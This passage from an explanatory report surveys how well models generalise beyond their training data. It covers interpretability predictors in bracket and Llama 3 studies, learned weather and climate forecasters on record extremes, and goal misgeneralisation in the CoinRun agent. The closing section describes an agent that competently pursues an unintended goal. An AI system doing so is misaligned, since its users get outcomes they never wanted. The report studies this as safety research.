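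The researchers repeated this with 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 for the original predictions. So the network applied the rules correctly even to boards that could never have come up in training. But the researchers put those boards into the network by hand, so the experiment tested only how the network chooses a move from a given board. The taxi network failed at the other stage, keeping track of its position.

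### Two rules for brackets

The Othello experiments explain how one network works. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether such observations can forecast behaviour. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets was valid. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly:

- **Counting:** the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones.
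- **Nesting:** the counts are equal, and at no point in the string have more brackets closed than opened.

The string "())(()" satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule, because its first three symbols open one bracket but close two. In the training data, every valid string satisfied both rules and every invalid one broke both. For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers kept 1,000 strings that satisfy only one of the rules.

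All 270 models scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On the 1,000 unfamiliar ones, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. The rest fell in between. Changing only the random seed sometimes shifted the rejection rate by more than 90 percentage points. This is a more extreme form of underspecification than D'Amour and colleagues found with photographs.

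Eighteen of the smallest models followed a third rule and accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening bracket. This rule would be right on only 75% of familiar strings, so the models can't have been relying on it there. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. A developer who listed every rule that fits the training data would have missed this one.

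### Forecasting the rule from attention

The researchers looked at how each attention head weighted the brackets when the model reached the end of a familiar string. They searched for heads whose weights separated the positions where too many brackets had closed from all the others, and called a head hierarchical if its weights did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

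Among the 180 models with more than one layer, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no hierarchical head.

The researchers also tested the forecasts on models left out of the fitting. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a model that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. For the last column, the researchers fitted the predictor without any models that shared both the tested models' number of layers and their weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameters.

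| Predictor | Models trained with familiar settings | Models trained with new settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If a developer has already tested many models built in the same way, the training settings are a better guide than internal evidence, and there is no need to look inside the model. Internal evidence is more useful for a new kind of model, where the settings predict almost nothing. But an AUC of 0.73 means that about one pair in four is ranked in the wrong order.

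A second experiment used 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. For example, "The bird will follow the dog that can swim" becomes "Will the bird follow the dog that can swim?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. For "The bird that can sing will fly", only moving the main auxiliary works. The researchers looked for attention heads that attended strongly to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences.

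Of the models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the correct rule, compared with about 40% of those without one. The published figures imply that the share among all the models was about 67%, only about 9 points lower than among models with the head. The head is therefore some evidence that a model follows the correct rule, but not enough to justify approving the model.

### A sign that works against the rule

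Li, Kaufmann and colleagues then tested whether the heads in the bracket models carried out the nesting rule. They forced every head in a model to spread its attention evenly, which erases any pattern. Disabling part of a network like this is called ablation. If the models relied on these patterns to apply the rule, they should have rejected fewer of the badly nested strings after the ablation.

That happened in models whose heads consistently picked out the positions where too many brackets had closed. Other heads did this only if the string also ended with too many closing brackets, and otherwise favoured the remaining positions. Both kinds of head were more common in models that followed the nesting rule. But when the researchers ablated heads of the second kind, the models rejected more of the badly nested strings, so those heads had been interfering with the rule even though they were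 more common in models that followed it.

However, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers sorted the heads for this comparison by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, which a forecaster wouldn't have. When they sorted by behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablating either kind tended to reduce rejections. About a quarter of the second kind behave like the first on unfamiliar strings, so the two ways of sorting pick out different heads. The heads that interfered with the rule are therefore not quite the ones the forecasts were based on. The question-forming models are a clearer example of a sign that isn't a cause, because ablating their heads changed the results by less than one percentage point on average.

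This distinction matters most when someone wants to act on the evidence. A developer choosing between finished models can use a sign without knowing why it works, much as a doctor can use a blood marker that doesn't cause the disease, but repairing a model requires knowing the cause. Training models to display the sign would also be risky, because they might then show the pattern without having learned the rule.

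Causal tests can also mislead if they are run only on familiar data. Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, which alone would suggest that the attention patterns hardly mattered, but it had large effects on unfamiliar strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The models may have had backup mechanisms that were good enough for familiar strings but not for others.

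### Checking whether a known mechanism is active

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) worked with a much larger model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They predicted whether each of the model's answers was correct, rather than which rule it followed. They reasoned that an answer is more likely to be right if it came from the same mechanism that produced right answers on familiar inputs.

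One of their tasks was to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found that a language model does this in two steps, by checking the price against the lower limit and then against the upper one. The researchers' main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Using familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, find the part of its activations that holds the result of one step, such as "above the lower limit".
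2. Run the model on a new prompt and copy that part.
3. Paste the copy into several of the familiar prompts, replacing what was there.
4. Count how often the answers change as the mechanism says they should.

Suppose the model answers yes when asked whether an item at £5 costs between £3 and £8. If it used the usual mechanism, the copied part should encode that the price is above the lower limit. Pasting that part into a familiar prompt where the price is below the lower limit should then change the answer from no to yes. If the answer stays no, the model probably reached its answer about the £5 item in some other way, which is a reason to distrust that answer.

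The second method, value probing, takes less computation. The researchers train a probe on familiar prompts to read the result of the step. If the probe gives a clear reading on a new prompt, they predict that the model's answer is correct.

They compared both methods with two existing ones. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own output. The other is a correctness probe, trained on right and wrong answers without regard to how the model does the task. The table gives the AUC for one unfamiliar version of each of the five tasks. For confidence and simulation, it uses the best reported variant of each.

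| Task and change | Confidence | Correctness probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a price within limits? (another currency sign) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Which name appears only once? (Chinese names) | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Which country is a city in? (all examples from Suriname) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exams (a misleading extra option) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
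| Obeying an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter (reworded) | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Simulation came first in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings. A method that does well on familiar data can still do poorly on unfamiliar data, as the correctness probe did on the price task. It scored 0.96 with dollar signs, higher than simulation's 0.91, but only 0.63 when the currency sign changed. The probe itself had apparently learned a shortcut, relying on features that went with right answers only in the familiar prompts.

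In the country task, the prompt included two examples from a single country, and the researchers varied which country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and simulation both had an AUC of 0.93. The task was harder with examples from Suriname. Accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC for confidence fell to 0.74, but the AUC for simulation stayed at 0.93.

None of these changes altered the task. If the limits included tax and the item's price didn't, the model could make both comparisons correctly and still give the wrong answer. Counterfactual simulation can detect that a mechanism has stopped working, but not that it no longer suits the problem.

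Simulation also depends on someone having found the mechanism. For the exam questions, which ranged from abstract algebra to international law, the researchers knew only how the model picks a lettered option. Simulation did slightly worse than confidence on the familiar version of that task (0.79 against 0.81). It also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to run again for every familiar prompt that receives a copy. The researchers lacked the computing power to try it on a 70-billion-parameter model.

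These results seem to conflict with the bracket experiments because the two studies predicted different things. Huang and colleagues found that the features a model uses are the most reliable predictors, whereas Li, Kaufmann and colleagues made good forecasts from patterns the model may not use. A by-product of learning a rule can reveal which of many models learned it, but it may be less useful for judging a single answer from one model, since it may appear whether or not the rule produced that answer. Huang and colleagues also found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

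### Results from 2026

Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the new inputs, but it doesn't need the right answers. The same is true of the method in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers 13 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models got a median of 87% of sums right in digits, but 36% in English words, 18% in Spanish words and 7% in Italian words.

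For each format, the researchers identified a model's circuit, which they defined as the 1% of its units that contributed most to its answers. On average, about a quarter of the units in the English circuit also belonged to the digit circuit, compared with about one in seven for Spanish and one in eight for Italian. Models with more overlap did better in English, with a correlation of 0.75.

The circuits also helped to predict which individual problems a model would solve. If a problem written in words hardly engaged the digit circuit, the model nearly always got it wrong. If the problem did engage the circuit, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed, which makes sense because a calculation that starts in the right place can still go wrong at several points. This kind of evidence is therefore better for showing that a model shouldn't be trusted than for showing that it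 should.

A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next word, predicted correctness at least as well as use of the digit circuit did. In one 8-billion-parameter model, uncertainty accounted for 12% of the variation in correctness in English and 20% in Spanish, while use of the digit circuit accounted for 11% and 5%. Uncertainty was much more reliable here than confidence was in the tests by Huang and colleagues, so developers should compare any internal predictor with the model's uncertainty before investing in it.

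Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, ranked 48 image classifiers by how stable their circuits were across different styles of picture. A classifier scores well if its circuit for dogs stays much the same from one style to another and remains different from its circuit for horses. The ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the classifiers' accuracy on an unfamiliar style, compared with 0.58 for a common measure based on activations. The paper's guarantee assumes that more accurate classifiers always have more stable circuits, which the researchers checked on their own collections of classifiers but did not prove. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best classifier is good enough to use.

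The leading general-purpose models are harder to study than any of these. They do far more varied work, so researchers know the mechanism behind only a small part of it. Outsiders usually can't see the activations at all. People can often read the reasoning that such a model writes out, but that reasoning is output and may not reflect what happens inside the model.

### Explanations can fail under the same shift

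Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a good explanation of a model's internals could reveal a brittle shortcut before it fails. They say that to do this, an explanation must be open to disproof, hold up when someone repeats the analysis on other data, and make correct predictions.

Their example shows why the second condition is hard to meet. Suppose a program translates English into Spanish, which often requires choosing between masculine and feminine forms. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that leads the program to choose masculine forms. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the program is biased, or to men, in which case it may be working properly. The researcher can't tell which from the training data, because the doctors and the men in it are the same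 people.

The cows-and-camels problem also applies to the researcher's explanation, because the data that didn't determine which rule the model learned don't determine what the explanation means either. Looking inside the model helps only if the researcher can find or invent inputs that separate the two readings, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in practice. Researchers used text in chat format to find an internal feature linked to a chatbot's refusals, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues also rate four common families of methods against their three standards, and none meets all three. They rate attention patterns as failing every standard, but the rating on prediction seems too harsh, at least for small models, given the results with brackets.

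Another response is to require explanations to be more stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tests whether circuits found on familiar data stay accurate and keep the same structure when the data shift. On ordinary photographs, its circuits used about a third of an image network and reached 95% accuracy, compared with 78% for the whole network. That is impressive compression, but a circuit that is more accurate than its network can't reproduce all of the network's mistakes, and anyone forecasting failures needs to know about those mistakes.

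### How many earlier models are needed

Even a stable explanation has to be calibrated before anyone can use it to make a forecast. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues could measure how well a hierarchical head predicted a model's behavior on unfamiliar strings because they knew how hundreds of models behaved on them. Those models had at most about 150,000 parameters, so training them took little compute. A company with a new general-purpose model may have only a handful of predecessors to compare it with.

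A few earlier models are also weak evidence that an internal sign predicts good behavior. If five models showed the sign and all five behaved well in new conditions, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate among such models is still 45%. Even that figure assumes the five were independent, and successive versions from one company are not. The company could train hundreds of small models to study the sign, but it would then have to assume that the sign means the same thing in a large model.

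Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by calibrating on thousands of prompts to one model, which is practical when people can check the answers. Developers can also avoid it by using the model's internals to decide what to test. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study of a counting task in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) inspected a model's attention patterns, worked out what kind of input should mislead it, and built such an input. This approach doesn't require earlier models for comparison, because running the model on the new input shows whether the prediction was right.

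## Weather forecasting: predictions checked against unprecedented events

Weather researchers can use real events to check whether a model that forecasts ordinary weather well also forecasts extremes well, which is seldom possible in medicine or engineering. They know what data the main learned forecasters trained on, the atmosphere regularly produces heat, wind or rain beyond any earlier record, and they have physics-based forecasts of those events for comparison.

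A numerical forecasting model divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the equations of physics to calculate how the wind, temperature and moisture in each cell will change. A learned forecaster instead uses a neural network that takes in the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six or twelve hours later. Repeating this step produces a forecast for ten days or more. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a numerical model. The equations apply to record-breaking storms just as they do to ordinary ones, whereas the network learns its rule from a few decades of examples. However, learned forecasters generally rely on numerical models for both their training data and their starting conditions, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026).

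### A forecaster trained without strong storms

Climate scientists use the term "gray swan" for an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an early learned forecaster. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

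The researchers took the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every snapshot of the global atmosphere in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. As a control, they made a training set of the same size by removing random snapshots but keeping all the strong storms. Two more sets each left out the strong storms from a single ocean basin. They trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the full data, 25 in all. They then tested the networks on storms from 2018 to 2023 that fell below 970 hPa, which corresponds to Category 5 in ERA5.

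| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| No strong tropical cyclones anywhere | Pressure hardly ever fell below 980 hPa |
| No strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Storms there intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | The same for storms there |

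In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained with strong storms reached Category 5 strength, about a day late. The networks trained without them predicted that the hurricane would first weaken and then slowly recover, and none of their forecasts fell below 980 hPa in five days. These networks also predicted weakening for storms that were already below 988 hPa when the forecast began, as if pulling them back towards the strengths in the training data. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that anything was wrong.

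The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included very low pressures, because pressure in storms outside the tropics often falls below 988 hPa. These examples didn't help, probably because the two kinds of storm work differently. Heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while contrasts between warm and cold air drive storms at higher latitudes. The winds in higher-latitude storms are also less closely related to pressure. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help, even though the input implicitly shows where each storm is. For 3 of the 13 test storms in the Western Pacific, the networks trained without strong cyclones from that region did about as well as those trained on all the data.

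Sun and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of extreme event because retraining takes a lot of compute. They expect other learned forecasters to have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way, but the experiment can't establish that. It also leaves open whether some network could extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

### Dubai's rain and storms elsewhere

In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km square. The highest such value for Dubai in the training data of three leading AI forecasting models was 33 mm. Yet five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm. The third model, FuXi, predicted the storm but kept the rainfall below 33 mm. ECMWF, the European weather centre, found that its own numerical model had also forecast the event accurately.

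Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, distinguish two ways a network could forecast such an event. In extrapolation, it learns from weaker storms in the same place. In translocation, it learns from storms elsewhere that were at least as strong and developed in a similar way. The Dubai storm was a regional gray swan, because the training data contained many comparable storms in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. A global gray swan would be stronger than any similar storm anywhere in the training data.

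To find out which explanation was right, the researchers fine-tuned GraphCast on altered data. They capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in storms elsewhere that were similar to Dubai's, and left Dubai's own history unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, whereas the change should have made little difference if the model had been extrapolating from Dubai's weaker storms. It still predicted the winds and pressure correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

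This is good evidence that the forecast depended on rainfall elsewhere, but weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate. The altered data still included the storms, but with no more than 30 mm of rain, so even a network able to extrapolate might have learned this false limit. Removing the storms entirely and retraining from scratch would be a cleaner test, but Sun and colleagues thought it would take too many resources.

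GraphCast also did badly on some events within the range of its global training data. For five storms that each brought over 90 mm of precipitation in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. So having a similar example in the training data doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

Smoothing may be one reason. Suppose 10 mm of rain will fall on one of two neighbouring towns, with equal probability. A forecast of 10 mm for one town and none for the other has a total squared error of 0 or 200, which averages 100. A forecast of 5 mm for both has a total squared error of 50 whichever town gets the rain. A network trained to minimise squared error will therefore learn to predict 5 mm for both, even though that never happens. Smoothing increases with the length of the forecast, as small details become less predictable. FuXi's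 forecast for Dubai one day ahead reached 44 mm, so smoothing probably explains much of its failure at five days.

### Errors that grow with the margin

How well a model forecasts a single storm is weak evidence of how well it forecasts in general. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) therefore collected every case in 2020 in which heat, cold or wind at a point on the map broke the record since 1979 for that place and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can account for many of these. They compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution numerical model.

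Across all weather in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On record-breaking events alone, HRES was better at almost every forecast length, and the same was true in 2018. The learned models predicted too few records and forecast them as too mild. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. HRES's errors on cold records stayed nearly constant, and it underestimated heat and wind records only slightly more as the margin grew. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

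Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, dispute that conclusion. All three learned models predict something close to the average of the possible outcomes, and even a perfect forecast of that average looks too mild if we select only the days that turned out extreme. Suppose temperatures and forecast errors both follow bell curves, and the forecasts account for a share R² of the variation in temperature. On days when the temperature was x degrees above normal, the forecasts will on average be too low by

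(1 − R²) × x.

If R² is 0.9 and the old record is 10°C above normal, the forecasts will be 1°C too low on days that equal the record and 1.5°C too low on days that beat it by 5°C. The error grows in proportion to how far the temperature is above normal, with no upper limit.

This makes a growing error weaker evidence of a cap, but it doesn't explain why HRES's errors grew so much less. Under the same assumptions, a perfect physics-based simulation with the same information would fall short by the same amount on average.

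The temperature results may partly reflect which data researchers treat as the truth. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the learned models against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's own analyses, which are the starting states of its forecasts. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when all were scored against ERA5, but larger errors when all were scored against ECMWF's analyses. HRES had smaller errors on wind records against either standard. The wind result therefore seems solid, but the temperature result depends on which standard is used, and neither dataset provides a way to decide between them.

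A record for one place in one month may be ordinary weather somewhere else, so these records may not have been new to the models. This is another test that may be less out-of-distribution than it looks. The errors are just as serious, but a lack of similar examples can't fully explain them.

### Forecasts of several possible outcomes

Newer learned models avoid much of the smoothing by producing an ensemble, a set of different possible forecasts. A forecaster can then see that a record is possible even if the average forecast is below it. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the records of 2022. They used a score that is based only on the part of the forecast beyond the old record and penalises both missed records and false alarms. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better at the old record. They scored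 55% to 62% better when the threshold was raised by two standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in monthly extremes.

Much of that growing advantage came from false alarms by the physics-based ensemble, which predicted heat beyond the higher threshold about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 cases passed that threshold. In those cases, the error of WeatherNext 2, one of the learned ensembles, was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's, although its overall score was 61% better. A city that wants fewer needless warnings might prefer WeatherNext 2 on this evidence, which doesn't show that it predicts the worst heat better. The results for cold were more convincing because all four learned ensembles also did better than the physics-based ensemble on the extreme cases that occurred. The results for wind were mixed.

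*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for heat. Learned ensembles beat ECMWF's in every region and at every forecast length, and missed fewer records. Measurements from weather stations confirmed this, so the result doesn't depend only on the choice between ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses. Not all learned forecasters now seem to fail on record heat, though the older models that predict a single outcome may still do so.

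### The test on 178 cyclones

Newer models also give different results on tropical cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three learned ensembles, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN (the method behind WeatherNext 2), on 125 cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For each storm, they measured how much probability a model gave to the places the storm reached.

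FGN did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of the 2025 storms that could be scored. GenCast did better than the ensemble on 68% of the earlier storms, and FourCastNet 3 did better on 58%. But GenCast and FGN usually underestimated peak winds in forecasts up to several days ahead. GenCast also had a larger wind error than FourCastNet 3 over much of that forecast range, despite a better overall score in the areas around cyclones.

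These results are compatible with the removed-storm experiment because they test a different claim. GenCast's training data ran from 1979 to 2018 and included decades of strong cyclones, so Chalumeau and colleagues tested it on new examples of a familiar kind of event. Sun and colleagues tested networks on storms stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data. Those networks still predicted the storms' paths about as well as the study's other networks did, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not themselves unusual. We would expect both studies to find accurate path forecasts and wind forecasts that are too weak. The new results do contradict the broader claim that learned models are generally worse than numerical ones in extreme weather.

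The weak winds may come partly from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, and GenCast and FGN stayed close to ERA5's strengths even after further training on ECMWF's operational analyses, which have stronger storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* supports this explanation with a model that also learned from a database of historical cyclones. On storms from 2023 to 2025, the model's forecasts of path, strength and size were on average about as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. Better examples may therefore be enough to correct the winds of familiar storms, but these results don't show that the model could forecast a storm stronger than any in the database.

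Chalumeau and colleagues also chose only storms that had formed, so their test can't show how often a model predicts a cyclone that never forms. Anyone issuing evacuation orders would want to know that.

### Climates that nobody has observed

Climate models are harder to judge than weather models because they predict conditions decades away. Researchers can check a five-day forecast within days, but they cannot wait until 2070 to choose a climate model. They can instead test a model on past trends or compare it with other models in simulations of a warmer world.

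Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator*, took the first approach with two models trained to predict weather a few hours or days ahead. ACE2 is entirely a neural network, while NeuralGCM combines a conventional program that solves the equations for large-scale air movements with a neural network that handles everything smaller. The researchers gave both models the observed sea temperatures and sea ice, ran each one 37 times, and compared the resulting trends from 1981 to 2014 with those in ERA5 and in physics-based models.

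The two learned models, ACE2 and NeuralGCM, both reproduced the extra warming of the Arctic, although the sea ice and sea temperatures they took as inputs already contained much of that signal. They also matched the warming high above the tropics, which the physics-based models exaggerated. Both underestimated the rise in extreme heat in the southwestern United States. Only ACE2 reproduced the drying of southern South America.

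Despite its built-in physics, NeuralGCM did no better than ACE2 overall, and it was clearly worse on warming at different heights over the middle latitudes. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the physics, because the models differed in other ways. ACE2 received the level of carbon dioxide as an input and NeuralGCM did not, and NeuralGCM's network may have had to compensate for errors in the program it was attached to. Still, a developer can't assume that adding some correct equations makes the whole model more accurate.

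The test also provides little evidence about how the models would perform in a warmer future. NeuralGCM's training data covered all 34 of the years tested, and ACE2's covered 19 of them. Rucker and colleagues describe the task as in-distribution. Physics is most likely to help in conditions for which there are no training examples, and this comparison didn't test those conditions.

To test a model on an unfamiliar climate, researchers raise the sea surface temperature everywhere by the same amount and see how the model's atmosphere responds. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026), the air near the surface in NeuralGCM warmed by 0.86°C for each degree of sea surface warming, less than in physics-based models. This is partly because NeuralGCM has no land surface that can dry out and heat up. Its rainfall changed by a plausible amount, but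 the air around the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere cooled too much over the tropics and warmed too much at higher latitudes. The model's equations evidently didn't prevent errors in the part fitted to data.

ACE2 has roughly passed a related test. *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns* (2025) describes warming one patch of ocean at a time in simulations and measuring the change in the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. ACE2's map of these effects had the same main features as maps from physics-based models, but its local responses were weaker. Historical trends could not have provided this evidence, because the oceans have never warmed one patch at a time.

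These experiments use physics-based models in place of the missing observations. Those models are a reasonable standard, but they overestimated the warming above the tropics in the historical test, so a learned model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

Carbon dioxide poses a further difficulty because it has risen steadily throughout the training period, so a network could use it to tell the year and attribute to it any other change over the same period. This is the cows-and-camels problem again. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) sets out a common test procedure for learned climate models. According to *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026), the models in that project don't take carbon dioxide as an input because of concerns about overfitting. The project instead tests them with seas 2°C and 4°C warmer. Leaving out carbon dioxide removes the misleading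 cue, but it also means the project can't test how the models would respond to the gas itself.

### Which tests would have given warning

Global averages barely showed the failures on strong cyclones. The FourCastNet networks trained without strong storms had about the same accuracy as the others over the whole globe, over the tropics and on weak cyclones. Cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the points on a global map, according to a figure that Chalumeau and colleagues cite. If a model's squared error triples at those points and stays the same everywhere else, its global average rises by just 1%. Scoring strong storms separately would reveal the failure, but only once such storms had occurred.

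Before then, developers can remove the strongest events from the training data and test the model on those. Failing this test predicts failure on stronger future events, provided that the step from moderate to strong storms resembles the step from strong to unprecedented ones. Each FourCastNet network took about a week to train on four processors, so a weather service could afford the test, though newer models are more expensive to train. The FourCastNet result covers only one kind of model and one kind of event. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a rainfall generator trained without 96 extreme storms, including Hurricane Harvey. It produced storms in the removed range, but the researchers had defined that range by combinations of duration and intensity, so a storm could fall inside it without setting a record for either. The generator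 also received an instruction to produce an extreme storm, which a forecaster doesn't get.

Simple checks of how far an event lay from the training data would have flagged an event that was forecast well and passed others that were forecast badly. A check on local rainfall would have flagged the Dubai storm, which GraphCast forecast well. A check on global pressure would have passed the Category 5 cyclones because the training data included equally low pressures outside the tropics, but the networks trained without strong storms forecast those cyclones badly. It would have been more useful to ask whether the training data contained an event of similar strength that worked in the same way. A meteorologist could have answered that in advance, but only by knowing which storms work alike. Even then, a "yes" would have made the forecasts seem too reliable for the five storms with over 90 mm of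 rain.

A check on physical consistency would not have identified the weaker networks either. In a real cyclone, the inward push of the pressure difference balances the effects of the air's curved path and the Earth's rotation. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, to much the same degree whether or not the training data included strong storms. GenCast and FGN reproduced the relation between wind and pressure well but made storms too weak.

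Developers also could not have relied on agreement between models. Zhang and colleagues found that the learned forecasters tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they share training data. The method of estimating accuracy from agreement, described earlier with tests on shifted data, would probably have overestimated accuracy.

If the historical record has too few extreme events to withhold from training, researchers can try to simulate more. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of a forecast of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered forecast, Fiona turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. A developer could give the same starting conditions to another forecasting model and see whether it predicts a weaker storm.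 But no observation can show which forecast is right, so the test is only as credible as the model that produced the storm.

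## General-purpose models, whose conduct in tests may not carry over

Researchers know which quantities a weather model predicts, and they can check its predictions against the next storm. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no fixed job. People use the same model to draft letters, write software and ask about their medicines, and developers turn it into an agent by letting it run programs or send messages. Nobody can define a domain of validation for uses like these, and NASA refers people who assess chatbots to other criteria.

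Suppose a tester tries to cover a general-purpose model's possible uses by dividing them into 200 kinds of task, 20 languages and 10 sets of tools, which makes 40,000 combinations. By the 3/n rule, each combination needs 300 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1%, or 12 million trials in all, and users would soon think of kinds of task that aren't on the list. The tester could avoid most of these trials by assuming that good results in one combination carry over to others, but that assumption is what needs testing. Developers also seldom publish their training data, so the tester often can't tell whether a task is new to the model or nearly identical to something it learned from.

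An agent can also fail by skilfully doing something its users never wanted, whereas an X-ray classifier can only fail by giving a wrong answer. Judging an agent in advance therefore takes evidence about its aims as well as its abilities.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple video game called CoinRun to study an agent's skill separately from its aim. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The game kept generating new levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a few, but during training the coin was always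 at the right-hand end.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, since the agent kept its skill on the new levels without pursuing the intended goal. It happened consistently across random seeds.

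"Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, just as the animal's shape and the colour of the ground had fitted the same photographs. This kind of error can have worse consequences in an agent than in an image classifier. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent without the necessary skill can only cause accidents, while one that capably pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad situations.

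To say that an agent has a wrong goal, and isn't merely malfunctioning, one needs a test for having a goal at all. The paper's definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ through the new environment. The first averages over possible goals R, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R).

The second, p_device(τ), averages in the same way over programs that pursue no goal. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and the first explanation makes its paths more probable, on average, than the second does. A simple device would fit an agent that held down the "right" key until it hit a wall very well, while a goal is a better fit for one that finds its way around varied obstacles to reach the end. The result depends on the weights used in the averages, and the researchers calculated these probabilities explicitly only in a small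 grid world. For CoinRun, they proposed a likely goal and ran further experiments, which favoured "move right" over "move to the wall".

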